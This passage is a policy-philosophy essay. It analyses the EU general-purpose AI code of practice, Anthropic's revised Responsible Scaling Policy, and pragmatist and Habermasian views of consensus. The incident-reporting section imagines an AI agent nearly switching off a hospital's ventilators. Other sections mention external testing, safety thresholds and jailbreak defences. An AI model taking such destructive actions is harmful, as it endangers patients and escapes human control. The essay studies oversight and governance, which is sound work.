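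Companies must still compile a list of possible risks from five broad types, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. The examples they must draw on include discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. Each company then determines which of the listed risks are systemic for its own model, but it must always treat the code's four named risks as systemic.

The code became weaker on discrimination between the second draft and the final text. The second draft would have required developers to analyse large-scale illegal discrimination and define an unacceptable level of it. Under the final text, if employers used a model to sort job applications and it marked down applicants with foreign names, the developer could conclude that the risk is not systemic and take no further steps.

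The second draft explained its changes in boxes, but the final chapter has none, so the drafters' reason for this change has to be inferred. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and the final text lists this as an essential characteristic. The drafters may have decided that discrimination doesn't fit this definition, because a crude model can discriminate as badly as an advanced one, though it can't give much help to someone building a biological weapon.

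This reading of the law is reasonable, but others are possible. The Act's definition also mentions fundamental rights, and an advanced model used by thousands of employers could spread a bias much further than one crude hiring tool. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested that the code was narrowing what legislators had agreed.

### Testing by outside evaluators

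The chairs recorded sharp disagreement about whether providers should have to let outsiders test their models before release. According to the notes in the European Commission's second draft, providers argued that there were too few qualified testers, that the testing could be unnecessary and onerous, and that a strict rule could become a pre-approval system. Other participants wanted mandatory testing for every model.

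The second draft required outside assessment of a risk if the company could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. Each condition can be justified on its merits, even if the result looks like a compromise, because outside testers are most useful when a model may bring a new danger or when the company cannot assess the danger alone.

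Samwald and colleagues made the final rule stricter. A company must now have outside evaluators test its model for each systemic risk unless one of two exceptions applies. One covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. The company must know the reference model in detail, and its own model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. A company therefore can't easily cite a rival's secret model as proof that its own adds no risk.

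The second exception applies when a company looks early for qualified evaluators and fails to find any. In the second draft, such a company only had to explain why it had relied on its own tests. The final text also requires it to treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Providers opposed a pre-approval requirement, and the code does not include one. Even if an evaluator reports that a model is dangerous, the provider still decides whether to release it. The provider must tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluator's findings affected that decision.

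The final text also suggests that testers need at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most evaluations. The hypothetical committee of seven would have found this too short, because its records showed flaws surfacing as late as the fifth week. But the code presents the figure as an example of a more general duty to give testers enough time to design, run and analyse their tests. An evaluator could cite that duty to ask for more time if a model's flaws were slow to appear.

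### How much risk is acceptable

The drafters strengthened the duty to stop but gave up on a common limit for acceptable risk. Under the second draft, companies were to define risk tiers, including one at which each risk would be unacceptable. "Where possible", they were to use a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", following any AI Office guidance on what was unacceptable.

The final text does not mention a comparable scale. Each company defines its own tiers, based mainly on what its models can do, and explains how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than anything the model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests are weak or people get around its safeguards.

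The final text has a firmer rule than the second draft on when companies must stop. In the second draft, companies promised to describe the conditions under which they would not proceed with a model. In the final text, they promise that they "will only proceed" if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must reduce the risks and reassess the model before proceeding, and withhold or recall it where necessary.

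All five firms in the invented example could sign this, and the 5 percent and 0.1 percent firms could each keep their own limit. But neither could then use a rival's upcoming launch as a reason to release a model above its limit, and the 5 percent firm would have to justify its limit to the AI Office. The firms promised considerably less when they agreed only on the word "acceptable".

The companies' existing policies help explain why a common scale was hard to agree on. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares several companies' safety frameworks with the code's provision on acceptable risk. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The versions from Anthropic and OpenAI predated the final code. A common scale would have required at least some of these companies to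 rewrite their policies, whereas under the final rule they mostly have to complete and defend the ones they already had.

Scientists also don't know how to measure some of these risks on a single scale, so the drafters may have dropped the single scale because it was unworkable. They could still have kept the words "where possible" and left the AI Office to develop a scale over time.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

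The provision on incidents became clearly stronger. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the second draft left them to judge what that meant in each case. Samwald and colleagues set deadlines for the first report, counted from the day when a company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
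- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law

A company must report harm even if it only suspects, with good reason, that its model was the cause. It must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks. The deadlines of two, ten and 15 days match those in Article 73 of the Act for high-risk AI systems, so the drafters probably borrowed figures that legislators had already accepted.

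The provision on serious incidents met little resistance. According to the notes to the second draft, respondents liked it but wanted to know what counted as a serious incident and how to report one. The final text explains that companies need to prepare for incidents because evidence can be lost or overwritten before anyone realises that one has happened.

The code says less about near misses. The first draft was inconsistent about whether companies had to report them, and the second only encouraged companies to do so. Under the final text, a company reporting a serious incident must include any information on near misses that is probably connected to it. If an AI agent nearly switched off a hospital's ventilators but a nurse stopped it in time, the developer would not have to file an incident report, although it might have to reassess the model.

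Several smaller provisions also changed between the second draft and the final text.

| Provision | Second draft | Final text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long companies keep incident records | 12 months | Five years | Stronger |
| How long companies can delay publication of outside evaluators' findings | 60 days | 30 business days, with rare exceptions | Stronger |
| When evaluators get access to a released model | Within 30 days of asking | No deadline | Weaker |
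| How often companies review their safety frameworks | Every six months | Every 12 months, or sooner if problems arise | Weaker |

The 60-day and 30-day figures in the second draft came from performance indicators that the chairs called preliminary.

### What the final text settles

The code specifies some things that the AI Act leaves open, such as what an "adequate" level of cybersecurity means. It requires companies to protect unreleased models against insiders and against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million (Samwald et al.). Companies must encrypt the model's files to a stated strength or provide equivalent protection. They don't have to withstand a foreign intelligence service unless they expect one to attack.

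Two outsiders would usually agree on whether a company had encrypted its files. They might disagree about whether its defences could withstand an attack by ten professionals, but they could hire ten to test them.

The code also bars companies from releasing a model without fully assessing its systemic risks. They must send the AI Office a report justifying the release, normally by the day the model goes on sale. Companies can't take legal action against outside evaluators who follow the rules on testing and disclosure.

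Other requirements depend on general terms. Safeguards must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Evaluations must be at least "state of the art". In the second draft, this meant methods that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best. In the final text, it means the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond "best practice", which is defined as whatever the providers accept as the best methods. The companies therefore have a large part in setting the minimum, and an outsider may find it hard to prove that one of them has fallen short.

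The second draft also had numerical targets, such as that 80 percent of the evaluations used for the highest risk tier be state of the art. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped these targets. That removed some of the most checkable parts of the text, but not all of the targets were good. A company with eight state-of-the-art evaluations and four poor ones could have reached 80 percent without improving safety, by deleting two of the poor ones.

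### Who signed and who refused

Kris Yotam's wiki page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral as signatories. Google signed with reservations. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote in July 2025 that the Act and the code risked slowing AI development in Europe. He also worried about copyright, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Google's signature looks more like what Weinstock calls compromise than consensus.

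xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act.

A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the Act, but it must find another way to show that it does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than non-signatories. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the text persuaded the company, which may have signed only because that seemed the easiest way to comply with the Act.

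### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, get access to models and have them recalled, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Under the Act, it can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were already on the market when the rules took effect have a two-year grace period, until August 2027, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

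By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for four months, too short a time to show how strictly it will read words such as "appropriate" or whether it will challenge a company's chosen level of acceptable risk. Outsiders may also struggle to follow its decisions, because companies send their full risk reports to the AI Office in confidence and have to publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. If the AI Office rejects a company's reasoning in private, other companies won't learn what the rule means.

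The AI Office also needs people who can judge the reports it receives. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that governing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments struggle to provide. They also argue that the Act's framework assumes a model's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is less true of agents that plan and use tools on their own.

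Under the second draft, the AI Office was to review the code regularly and could encourage updates as the technology changed. The chairs also expected that the code might serve as a bridge until Europe had harmonised standards for general-purpose models. At each revision, companies will be able to push again to loosen provisions they dislike, while their critics try to restore what the drafters removed.

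### Dilution or correction

People who think lobbying diluted the code can point to the missing common scale, the removal of discrimination from the list and the companies' separate workshops. Gardhouse and colleagues warn more generally that giving providers wide discretion and a role in setting standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents. But CSET judges that the safety chapter sets a minimum "far beyond current industry practices". Lobbying may have made the code weaker than earlier drafts and still left it demanding more than companies were doing before.

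At least one change between drafts looks like a genuine correction. The first draft required a company's report to the AI Office to match the documents it had used internally to make its decision. Some respondents objected that this was onerous and that legal departments would demand strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The chairs removed the requirement and asked instead for the reasoning behind each release decision. The respondents had identified a specific way the rule could make models less safe, and the replacement kept most of the rule's purpose.

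The loss of the common scale is harder to defend in this way. The final chapter gives no reason for it and includes no replacement, and the change spares companies direct comparison of their limits. This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change, because the chairs may have decided on their own that no such scale was feasible. But when a change benefits the companies and nobody has published a reason for it, outsiders can reasonably suspect dilution. The removal of discrimination falls in between, because it has a plausible legal basis but the people who lost protection were probably not in the workshops.

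The rules on outside testing and incident reporting became stricter during the negotiation, which probably would not have happened if companies had controlled the outcome. Two premises of the argument that consensus strips a standard of content did not hold here, because the chairs could keep a measure over a company's objection and a company that refused to sign still had to comply with the Act. If the code had failed, the Commission could have imposed common rules under Article 56. Companies therefore had a reason to accept some rules they disliked, which they would not have had in a purely voluntary negotiation.

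## The pragmatist account of consensus

The chairs of the EU code rewrote it three times before any company had to follow it. Pragmatist philosophers would expect the most useful revisions to come later, after people have lived under the rules. Pragmatism began in the United States in the 1870s with Charles Sanders Peirce, a scientist and logician, and John Dewey applied it to ethics and politics in the first half of the twentieth century. Both valued agreement that people reach by investigating a problem, but they didn't think agreeing on something makes it right, and they expected further investigation to overturn some of what people had agreed on.

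### Peirce on truth and agreement

In "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878), Peirce wrote that by truth we mean the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". He meant the opinion investigators would reach if they inquired far enough, which may differ from what any actual group believes today. If a committee unanimously declares a model safe and the model then helps someone poison a reservoir, the committee was already wrong when it made the declaration.

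Peirce also cared how people came to agree. In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877), he described people who cling to what they already think, authorities that impose a single doctrine, and philosophers who adopt whatever seems agreeable to reason. All can produce agreement for a time, but they have no reliable way to find out they are wrong. Scientists do, because they test their beliefs against something that doesn't depend on what anybody thinks.

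Peirce's doctrine of fallibilism holds that even scientists can be wrong about any particular fact. The philosopher Jonathan Moreno adds in *Consensus, Role and Authority of* that, for a fallibilist, certifying a belief as true takes a community, not an individual. A committee's agreement is therefore some evidence that a standard is sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on what could have changed the members' minds. Agreement among seven people who have read the testing records and argued about them is better evidence than agreement among 700 who have heard the same sales pitch.

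Peirce was wary of running practical morality this way, while Dewey was bolder. According to Rydenfelt's *Pragmatism and Experimental Bioethics* (2023), Peirce argued at one time that people should keep relying on instinct and sentiment for their moral views.

### Dewey on moral rules as hypotheses

Dewey thought that people should treat moral rules as working hypotheses. People use a rule to decide how to respond to a certain kind of situation, and they judge the rule by the results of acting on it. Miller, Fins and Bacchetta (1996), in *Clinical Pragmatism*, give the example of a doctor's duty to preserve life. Machines can now keep patients alive in a terrible state or draw out their deaths. Doctors and courts have therefore modified the duty so that a patient may refuse treatment whose burdens outweigh its benefits.

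Dewey also distinguished what people desire from what is desirable. Many smokers enjoy cigarettes, but many Americans quit after medical research showed that smoking harms them. Their enjoyment was real and gave them a reason to ask whether smoking was worth it, but it wasn't enough to settle the question.

He thought a rule that has survived long use has something in its favour, so he didn't want to discard the old rules and start again. He also didn't think people should reconsider every rule every day. Miller and colleagues read him as saying that a principle is a hypothesis while people are still working out what to do, but that once they decide it should govern a situation, the decision binds them. This qualification matters for safety promises, because a promise means little if the company can reconsider it whenever keeping it becomes expensive.

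### Clinical pragmatism step by step

Miller and colleagues turned Dewey's ideas into an approach to hospital ethics they call clinical pragmatism. It follows five steps from Dewey's *How We Think* (1910). Suppose an 80-year-old man with failing lungs keeps pulling at his breathing tube, while his daughter asks the doctors to do everything they can.

1. Someone senses that something is wrong. A nurse reports that the man seems distressed.
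2. The people involved define the problem. They find out whether he is in pain, confused or refusing treatment, and what he used to say about such situations.
3. They suggest a solution, such as five more days on the ventilator with better pain relief.
4. They think through what it would involve, including what five days would do to him and what they would try next.
5. They carry out the plan and watch what happens.

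If he is no better on the fifth day, the family and the doctors go back to an earlier step. Besides learning that the ventilator failed, the daughter might realise from watching him that she cares more about his comfort than about how long he lives. Miller and colleagues borrow the image of a corkscrew for this process, which circles back but also moves forward.

The method is meant to be democratic. The doctor and patient work out a plan together, rather than the doctor giving orders or the patient simply choosing from a list of options. They may have to establish who has the final say if they can't agree.

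### Consensus as a condition of inquiry

Moreno, who studied hospital ethics committees, asked why anyone should defer to what such a committee agrees on. He concluded that consensus is primarily a condition of inquiry rather than its goal. People can't investigate a problem together until they agree on a few things, such as that the problem exists and that none of them is sure of the answer. In his encyclopedia entry, Moreno describes members who arrive puzzled rather than committed to a position. He also expects them to consider unpopular views and to hear from everyone with a stake in the outcome.

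The hypothetical committee of seven would need to agree on what counts as a serious flaw and whose testing records to trust. It could then start with a figure of six weeks that was merely a compromise, because members could use later records to check whether six weeks was enough. Without that agreement, they would have no shared way to tell whether they had made a mistake, even if they had chosen the figure unanimously.

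Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, describes what can go wrong when agreement becomes the goal. An American presidential commission on medical ethics could only persuade, so its chairman wanted its members to be as close to unanimous as possible. Its staff wanted to call health care a right, but most commissioners didn't. The commission settled on the weaker claim that society has an obligation to provide access to care. Critics complained that the commission had taken a useful political argument away from poor patients and avoided the underlying dispute about justice.

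In Benjamin's account, a hospital committee spent two years on whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses could refuse lifesaving blood transfusions, and it couldn't agree. It therefore described the competing principles and left each decision to the patient and her clinician. This was more honest than a vague policy, but it gave the doctors less guidance than they had asked for.

Committee members don't need to share a moral theory. Moreno thinks that agreement on a specific case is often enough, and that pushing for deeper agreement can break up the group. Benjamin cites a commission on human experiments whose 11 members agreed on detailed recommendations but not on the reasons for them. The Catholics gave Catholic reasons, and the humanists gave humanist ones. Sunstein calls agreements of this kind "incompletely theorized".

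Pragmatists disagree about how much good discussion can achieve by itself. Moreno wants a committee to worry about whether its proceedings were fair and accurate, rather than how close it came to an objectively right answer. Rydenfelt considers discussion only one stage of an inquiry, which continues after consensus because the parties still have to try out what they agreed on. For safety standards, Rydenfelt's emphasis seems better, since even a fair committee can approve a test that misses dangerous models.

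### What a standard would have to include

A committee that took this seriously would state in the six-week clause what results would make it reconsider the figure, such as more than a tenth of serious flaws first appearing after release, or ten tests in a row finding nothing new after the third week. The first result would show that six weeks is too short, and the second that it is too long. Members can agree on these conditions most easily before anyone knows the results.

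Such a standard would be provisional, but developers would have to follow it until the committee changed it. A developer that had privately concluded that four weeks were enough for testers would still have to give them six.

The standard would earn its authority by solving the problem for the people it affects, such as patients whose hospital relies on the model. Convenience for the companies would not be enough. Dewey called exclusion from decisions "a subtle form of suppression", because others then decide what is good for people who have had no chance to work it out themselves. This account resembles output legitimacy, except that the people affected help judge the output. A new standard has no results yet, so its authority must at first rest on the record of similar rules and the quality of the investigation behind it.

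Testing rules by their consequences is of limited use when a consequence might be a catastrophe. A committee can learn from a flawed chatbot and improve its rules, but it may not get the chance to do so after an engineered pandemic. Rydenfelt points out that people can also test policies in imagination and draw on the experience of earlier generations. Both help, but imagined results are easier to skew towards what one already wants. A standard for catastrophic risks therefore needs early warning signs, such as near misses, and someone other than the developer to watch for them.

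### Whether consequences can choose between policies

The bioethicist John Arras rejected Dewey's experimental ethics in a 2002 article, and Rydenfelt calls his argument the standard objection. It has three premises.

1. A trial of a policy shows only what happens when people follow it.
2. To judge from the results whether the policy is good, people must already know which results are good.
3. They can get this knowledge only from principles they held beforehand or from what they happen to like.

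If all three are true, the pragmatist either borrows principles from somewhere else or accepts whatever the group likes.

Suppose a regulator tries the six-week rule for a year. Outside testers catch 30 serious flaws before release, and a tool for diagnosing cancer reaches hospitals a month late. A developer and a consumer group could accept these facts and still disagree about whether to keep the rule.

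Dewey would reject the first premise. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that people who act on a desire learn about the desire as well as the means of satisfying it. They may get what they wanted and find that it wasn't worth having, or wasn't worth what they gave up for it. He thought nothing could be more contrary to common sense than denying this. He is surely right, since some people work for years to get a job and then hate it. The daughter at the hospital learned something similar.

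The second premise is harder to dismiss. Rydenfelt discusses a defender of Dewey who suggested that a surgeon can judge an operation by how well the patient recovers. But this assumes that recovery is good, which the operation itself can't show. Similarly, research on smoking changed people's habits because they already valued their health.

Rydenfelt answers that scientists depend on assumptions too. A chemist who measures a boiling point assumes that her thermometer works. She doesn't have to prove this first, and she can check the thermometer later if the readings look odd. Similarly, a committee can assume that health matters while it tests a safety rule, and examine how much health matters later, when another case puts it in conflict with something else. So the second premise is true, but it doesn't follow that the borrowed values are fixed for ever.

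The comparison works only if something corresponds to the thermometer reading. Rydenfelt proposes feelings such as indignation, drawing on Peirce's theory of signs. On this view, a feeling is a response to an object and can fit it well or badly. Someone outraged by a policy's results has some evidence that the policy is wrong, but could be mistaken. This differs from simply accepting what people like, because people can discover that a feeling came from drink, habit or closeness to someone involved.

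If Rydenfelt is right, the third premise is false, because people can also get values from experience and keep correcting them. But the analogy is weaker than he suggests. Chemists from different cultures can read the same thermometer, and they have established ways to tell which of two thermometers is wrong. Nobody has a comparable way to tell which of two people is wrong when they feel differently about delaying a cancer tool by a month. Rydenfelt admits that judgments based on feelings are imprecise and thinks the obstacles are practical. Perhaps they are, but a committee that has to decide next spring can't wait for somebody to remove them.

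The result of an inquiry also depends on whose experience counts. If only developers report on the six-week rule, they may find it tiresome and conclude that it failed. Dewey can reply that an inquiry which ignores half the evidence is a bad inquiry. That gives the committee a reason to ask patients what happened to them, but not to care about the answer. For example, a company could listen closely to the people it had harmed and use what it learned only to avoid lawsuits.

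Pragmatism therefore needs at least one commitment that it can't get from experiments alone, namely that harm to outsiders matters in its own right. (Jürgen Habermas, whom some pragmatists follow here, looked for such commitments in the rules of argument.) Arras was right to that extent. The commitment is modest, though, and most people who write safety standards would claim to hold it already.

### The promise to pause

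The Frontier AI Safety Commitments show how hard it can be to apply the pragmatist account. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government, each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, taking advice from governments where appropriate, and publish them before the next summit in early 2025. In the extreme, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds (ETO AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Yoshua Bengio, who later helped chair the EU code, welcomed the commitment to halt (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Seoul Summit*).

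Anthropic had made a similar promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model became capable enough to be dangerous in certain ways, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further.

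On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved many of the stricter ones it had planned into the recommendations, which it does not commit to following alone. It will still delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. It has not promised to stop if an equally advanced competitor is careless about safety.

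In exchange, the company will now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' dangers and its reasons for going ahead. It will also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it will grade itself on but doesn't treat as binding.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Studies like this also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

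The company's two other reasons were that governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that some of the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND has described a level of security that would stop the most capable state hackers, and judged it "currently not possible".

The policy itself emphasizes competition most. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, those others would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

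Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the change was mainly about learning from design flaws. The old policy had pushed staff to build much better defences against people who trick models into helping with weapons, which he counts as a partial success. But he also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models hadn't reached the next thresholds, because reaching them could have required a pause of years. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call. Still, a rule that tempts people to underestimate danger has a serious defect, and Dewey would expect people to discover this kind of defect by living with the rule.

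### What the critics said

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Freund worry that the company is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and they doubt that saying so in a Risk Report would have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promise but not the new reports. Although outsiders review some reports, Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

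They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the competition problem, the company should push harder for it. A reader who replied to Karnofsky's post had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments. The reader was more saddened that Karnofsky seemed to be shirking responsibility on government regulation, as the reader thought Amodei had been doing for a while.

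Despite all this, Williams and Freund ended up fairly positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred that it admit this rather than leave in place a promise it would break.

### Whether evidence or competition drove the change

One way to separate the two is to ask which of Anthropic's reasons would still support dropping the promise if the company had no rivals. Ambiguous tests would not, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous has a reason to be more careful. Anthropic itself responded that way in May 2025, when it added safeguards as a precaution. The impossibility of some safeguards would not either, because Anthropic had promised to stop in exactly that situation.

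Karnofsky's point about pressure on staff holds up better, since a pause would be expensive even for a monopolist. But it could equally support letting an outside body decide when a model has crossed a threshold. That would take the decision away from the people under pressure while keeping the consequence of crossing the threshold.

That leaves competition, which seems to have been decisive for the pause. Karnofsky more or less accepts this. He writes that slowing down might be right if the rest of the industry would reliably do the same, but he doesn't think that is plausible. Experience explains other parts of the revision better. For example, Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025 and found it useful enough to make such reports regular.

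Competition can still be a legitimate reason to give up a promise to pause. A pragmatist judges a rule by its results in the world as it is, and a pause that handed the lead to a reckless company might make everyone less safe. But there is little evidence for this prediction. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before seeing what would happen if it kept it. It relied on its own prediction, and it stood to lose a great deal of money if it concluded that a pause would go well.

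The old policy also had a provision for rivals. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, provided Anthropic also pressed the American government to act. Anthropic could have kept its promise until it needed this exception. Karnofsky thought using the exception would have taught other companies to drop their promises whenever they became inconvenient. That is a fair worry, but abandoning the promise early may have taught them much the same lesson.

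The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge. Karnofsky believes Anthropic has not yet proceeded with a high-risk system, so it may not have broken the pledge. But the company could now judge the risk unacceptably high, explain itself in a Risk Report and proceed anyway, which the pledge appears to forbid. It might avoid a contradiction by raising its thresholds, since each signatory sets its own. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 doesn't mention Seoul.

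Another signatory, OpenAI, had made a similar allowance for competitors before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI did pause testing that September, but stopping some tests after an incident is a far smaller sacrifice than the years-long pause Karnofsky had in mind.

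Anthropic revised its policy four more times by July 2026, and the changes went in both directions. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also says the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises don't cover. This may be sincere, but it doesn't commit the company to pausing.

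The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been less stable. Anthropic changed its definition in February, April and July. It said it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement and has found this difficult to define. That may well be true, and definitions often improve with use. But because Anthropic must also act on the threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is revising the definition to measure the danger better or to keep its models below the threshold.

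Anthropic's new approach would be easier to judge if the company had published in advance what would count against it. Karnofsky offers a partial test by predicting that the Roadmap will motivate staff nearly as much as the threat of a pause did, because missing a public goal would embarrass the company. If Anthropic misses important goals and no one faces consequences, or if it discloses an unacceptable danger in a Risk Report and neither governments nor rivals respond, that would be good evidence that it should have kept its earlier promise.

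## The deliberative-democratic account of consensus

Pragmatists could not show by experiment alone that harm to outsiders matters in its own right. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) thought people commit themselves to a principle like this whenever they argue in earnest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he held that a speaker implicitly guarantees that she could give good reasons for what she says, and that her hearers are free to answer yes or no. On this view, a developer that publicly calls its model safe enough to release owes reasons to anyone the model might harm. Deliberative democrats use this idea to test a rule by asking whether it could survive a discussion on equal terms among everyone it affects.

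### Habermas's discourse principle

Habermas (1998) holds that people can claim that a norm is valid only if it "could meet with the agreement of all those concerned" as participants in a practical discourse, meaning a discussion of what to do in which only reasons count. He calls this test the discourse principle, or (D). In a 1983 essay, he listed the rules of such a discussion. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, question or introduce any claim, and express wishes and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them.

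Moral norms have to pass a stricter test, which Habermas called (U). Everyone affected must be able to accept, without coercion, how everybody following the norm would foreseeably affect each person's interests. For the six-week testing clause, "everyone" includes patients who would wait longer for a diagnostic tool and people whom a flawed model might injure.

Immanuel Kant asked each person to work out alone which rules everyone could follow. Habermas thinks this was reasonable only while people could assume that others lived and thought much as they did. Now each person has to test a norm from her own understanding of herself and the world. A safety team in San Francisco can try to imagine what a farmer in Kenya would accept from an AI adviser, but it will probably assume that the farmer sees risk the way people in San Francisco do.

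Habermas also contrasts communicative action, in which people seek agreement on reasons, with strategic action, in which they try to influence others to get what they want. Developers who accept six weeks of testing in exchange for deleting a clause on whistleblowers are acting strategically. Critics cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reply that strategic actors can cooperate stably, as the two firms with a binding 1 percent ceiling would. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas accepted bargaining as part of politics if the parties bargain on fair terms and nobody is exploited. The two firms' deal might be fair to the firms, but that does not make it fair to the people living with the remaining 1 percent risk, who were not party to it.

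### Joshua Cohen's ideal procedure

In "Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy" (1989), the philosopher Joshua Cohen argued that political decisions are legitimate only if they could be the object of "a free and reasoned agreement among equals". He described an ideal procedure with four features.

1. It is free. Participants are bound only by the results of their deliberation and by its preconditions, and they treat the fact that they reached a decision this way as sufficient reason to comply.
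2. It is reasoned. Participants must give reasons for proposing, supporting or criticising something, and those reasons alone settle what happens to a proposal.
3. The participants are equal, both formally and substantively. Each can put issues on the agenda, propose solutions and offer reasons, and each has an equal voice in the decision. Differences in money and power don't affect anyone's chance to contribute.
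4. It aims at consensus, by looking for reasons that persuade everyone committed to acting on the results.

Joshua Cohen accepted that participants might not find such reasons, in which case they vote under some form of majority rule. He thought this still differs from polling people on what they want, because "I'd prefer it" is not a reason that others can be expected to accept. Participants therefore have to look for better reasons, and may change their minds while doing so.

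ISO and IEC come fairly close to formal equality among their members, since each participating country has one vote. They are much further from substantive equality, because campaign groups can't match the time that company experts spend on standards.

### Could agree and did agree

Both philosophers wrote "could", which matters because people sometimes agree to a rule that would not survive a fair discussion, as the consumer delegate who gave up at the tenth meeting did. They also reject rules that would survive one, perhaps because the rules would cost them money. Meta's refusal to sign the EU code and Google's signature therefore don't show whether the code is valid. The Heritage Foundation's *Morality and Modernity*, a lecture critical of Habermas, quotes him as saying that discourse tests whether a norm can be impartially justified, "be it actually recognized or not".

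But "could agree" is easy to abuse. A company could write its own safety standard and claim that any reasonable person would accept it, without asking anyone. Habermas's objection to Kant is meant to prevent this. For Habermas, validity depends on a hypothetical agreement, but people can find out what everyone could accept only by actually talking to one another.

No real discussion includes everyone or gives them equal power, so an actual agreement is only evidence of what people would agree to under ideal conditions. Joshua Cohen wanted institutions to mirror his ideal procedure as far as possible. Neither he nor Habermas offers a way to measure whether a real procedure is close enough to the ideal, which makes it hard for a standards committee to defend its work on these grounds.

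### Walker and Lovat's argument for moral authority

Walker and Lovat apply Habermas's ideas at the hospital bedside and make a stronger claim for actual agreement. They hold that a properly conducted discussion and the consensus it produces both have moral authority.

The deliberative-democratic account starts from the fact that patients, families and clinicians hold different values. A doctor who imposes her own principles on a family that rejects them is using the family to carry out her moral vision. Citing a professional code doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the code suits this patient. The account's alternative is discussion among the people the decision will affect. Nobody may apply pressure, anyone may question an argument, and experts must explain their technical terms. The process has authority because it takes each participant's values seriously,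 and the outcome has authority because the participants have tested their principles against the case and have all agreed to act on the result.

If they fail to agree, some people's values have trumped other people's, and the group can't be sure that its decision has moral authority.

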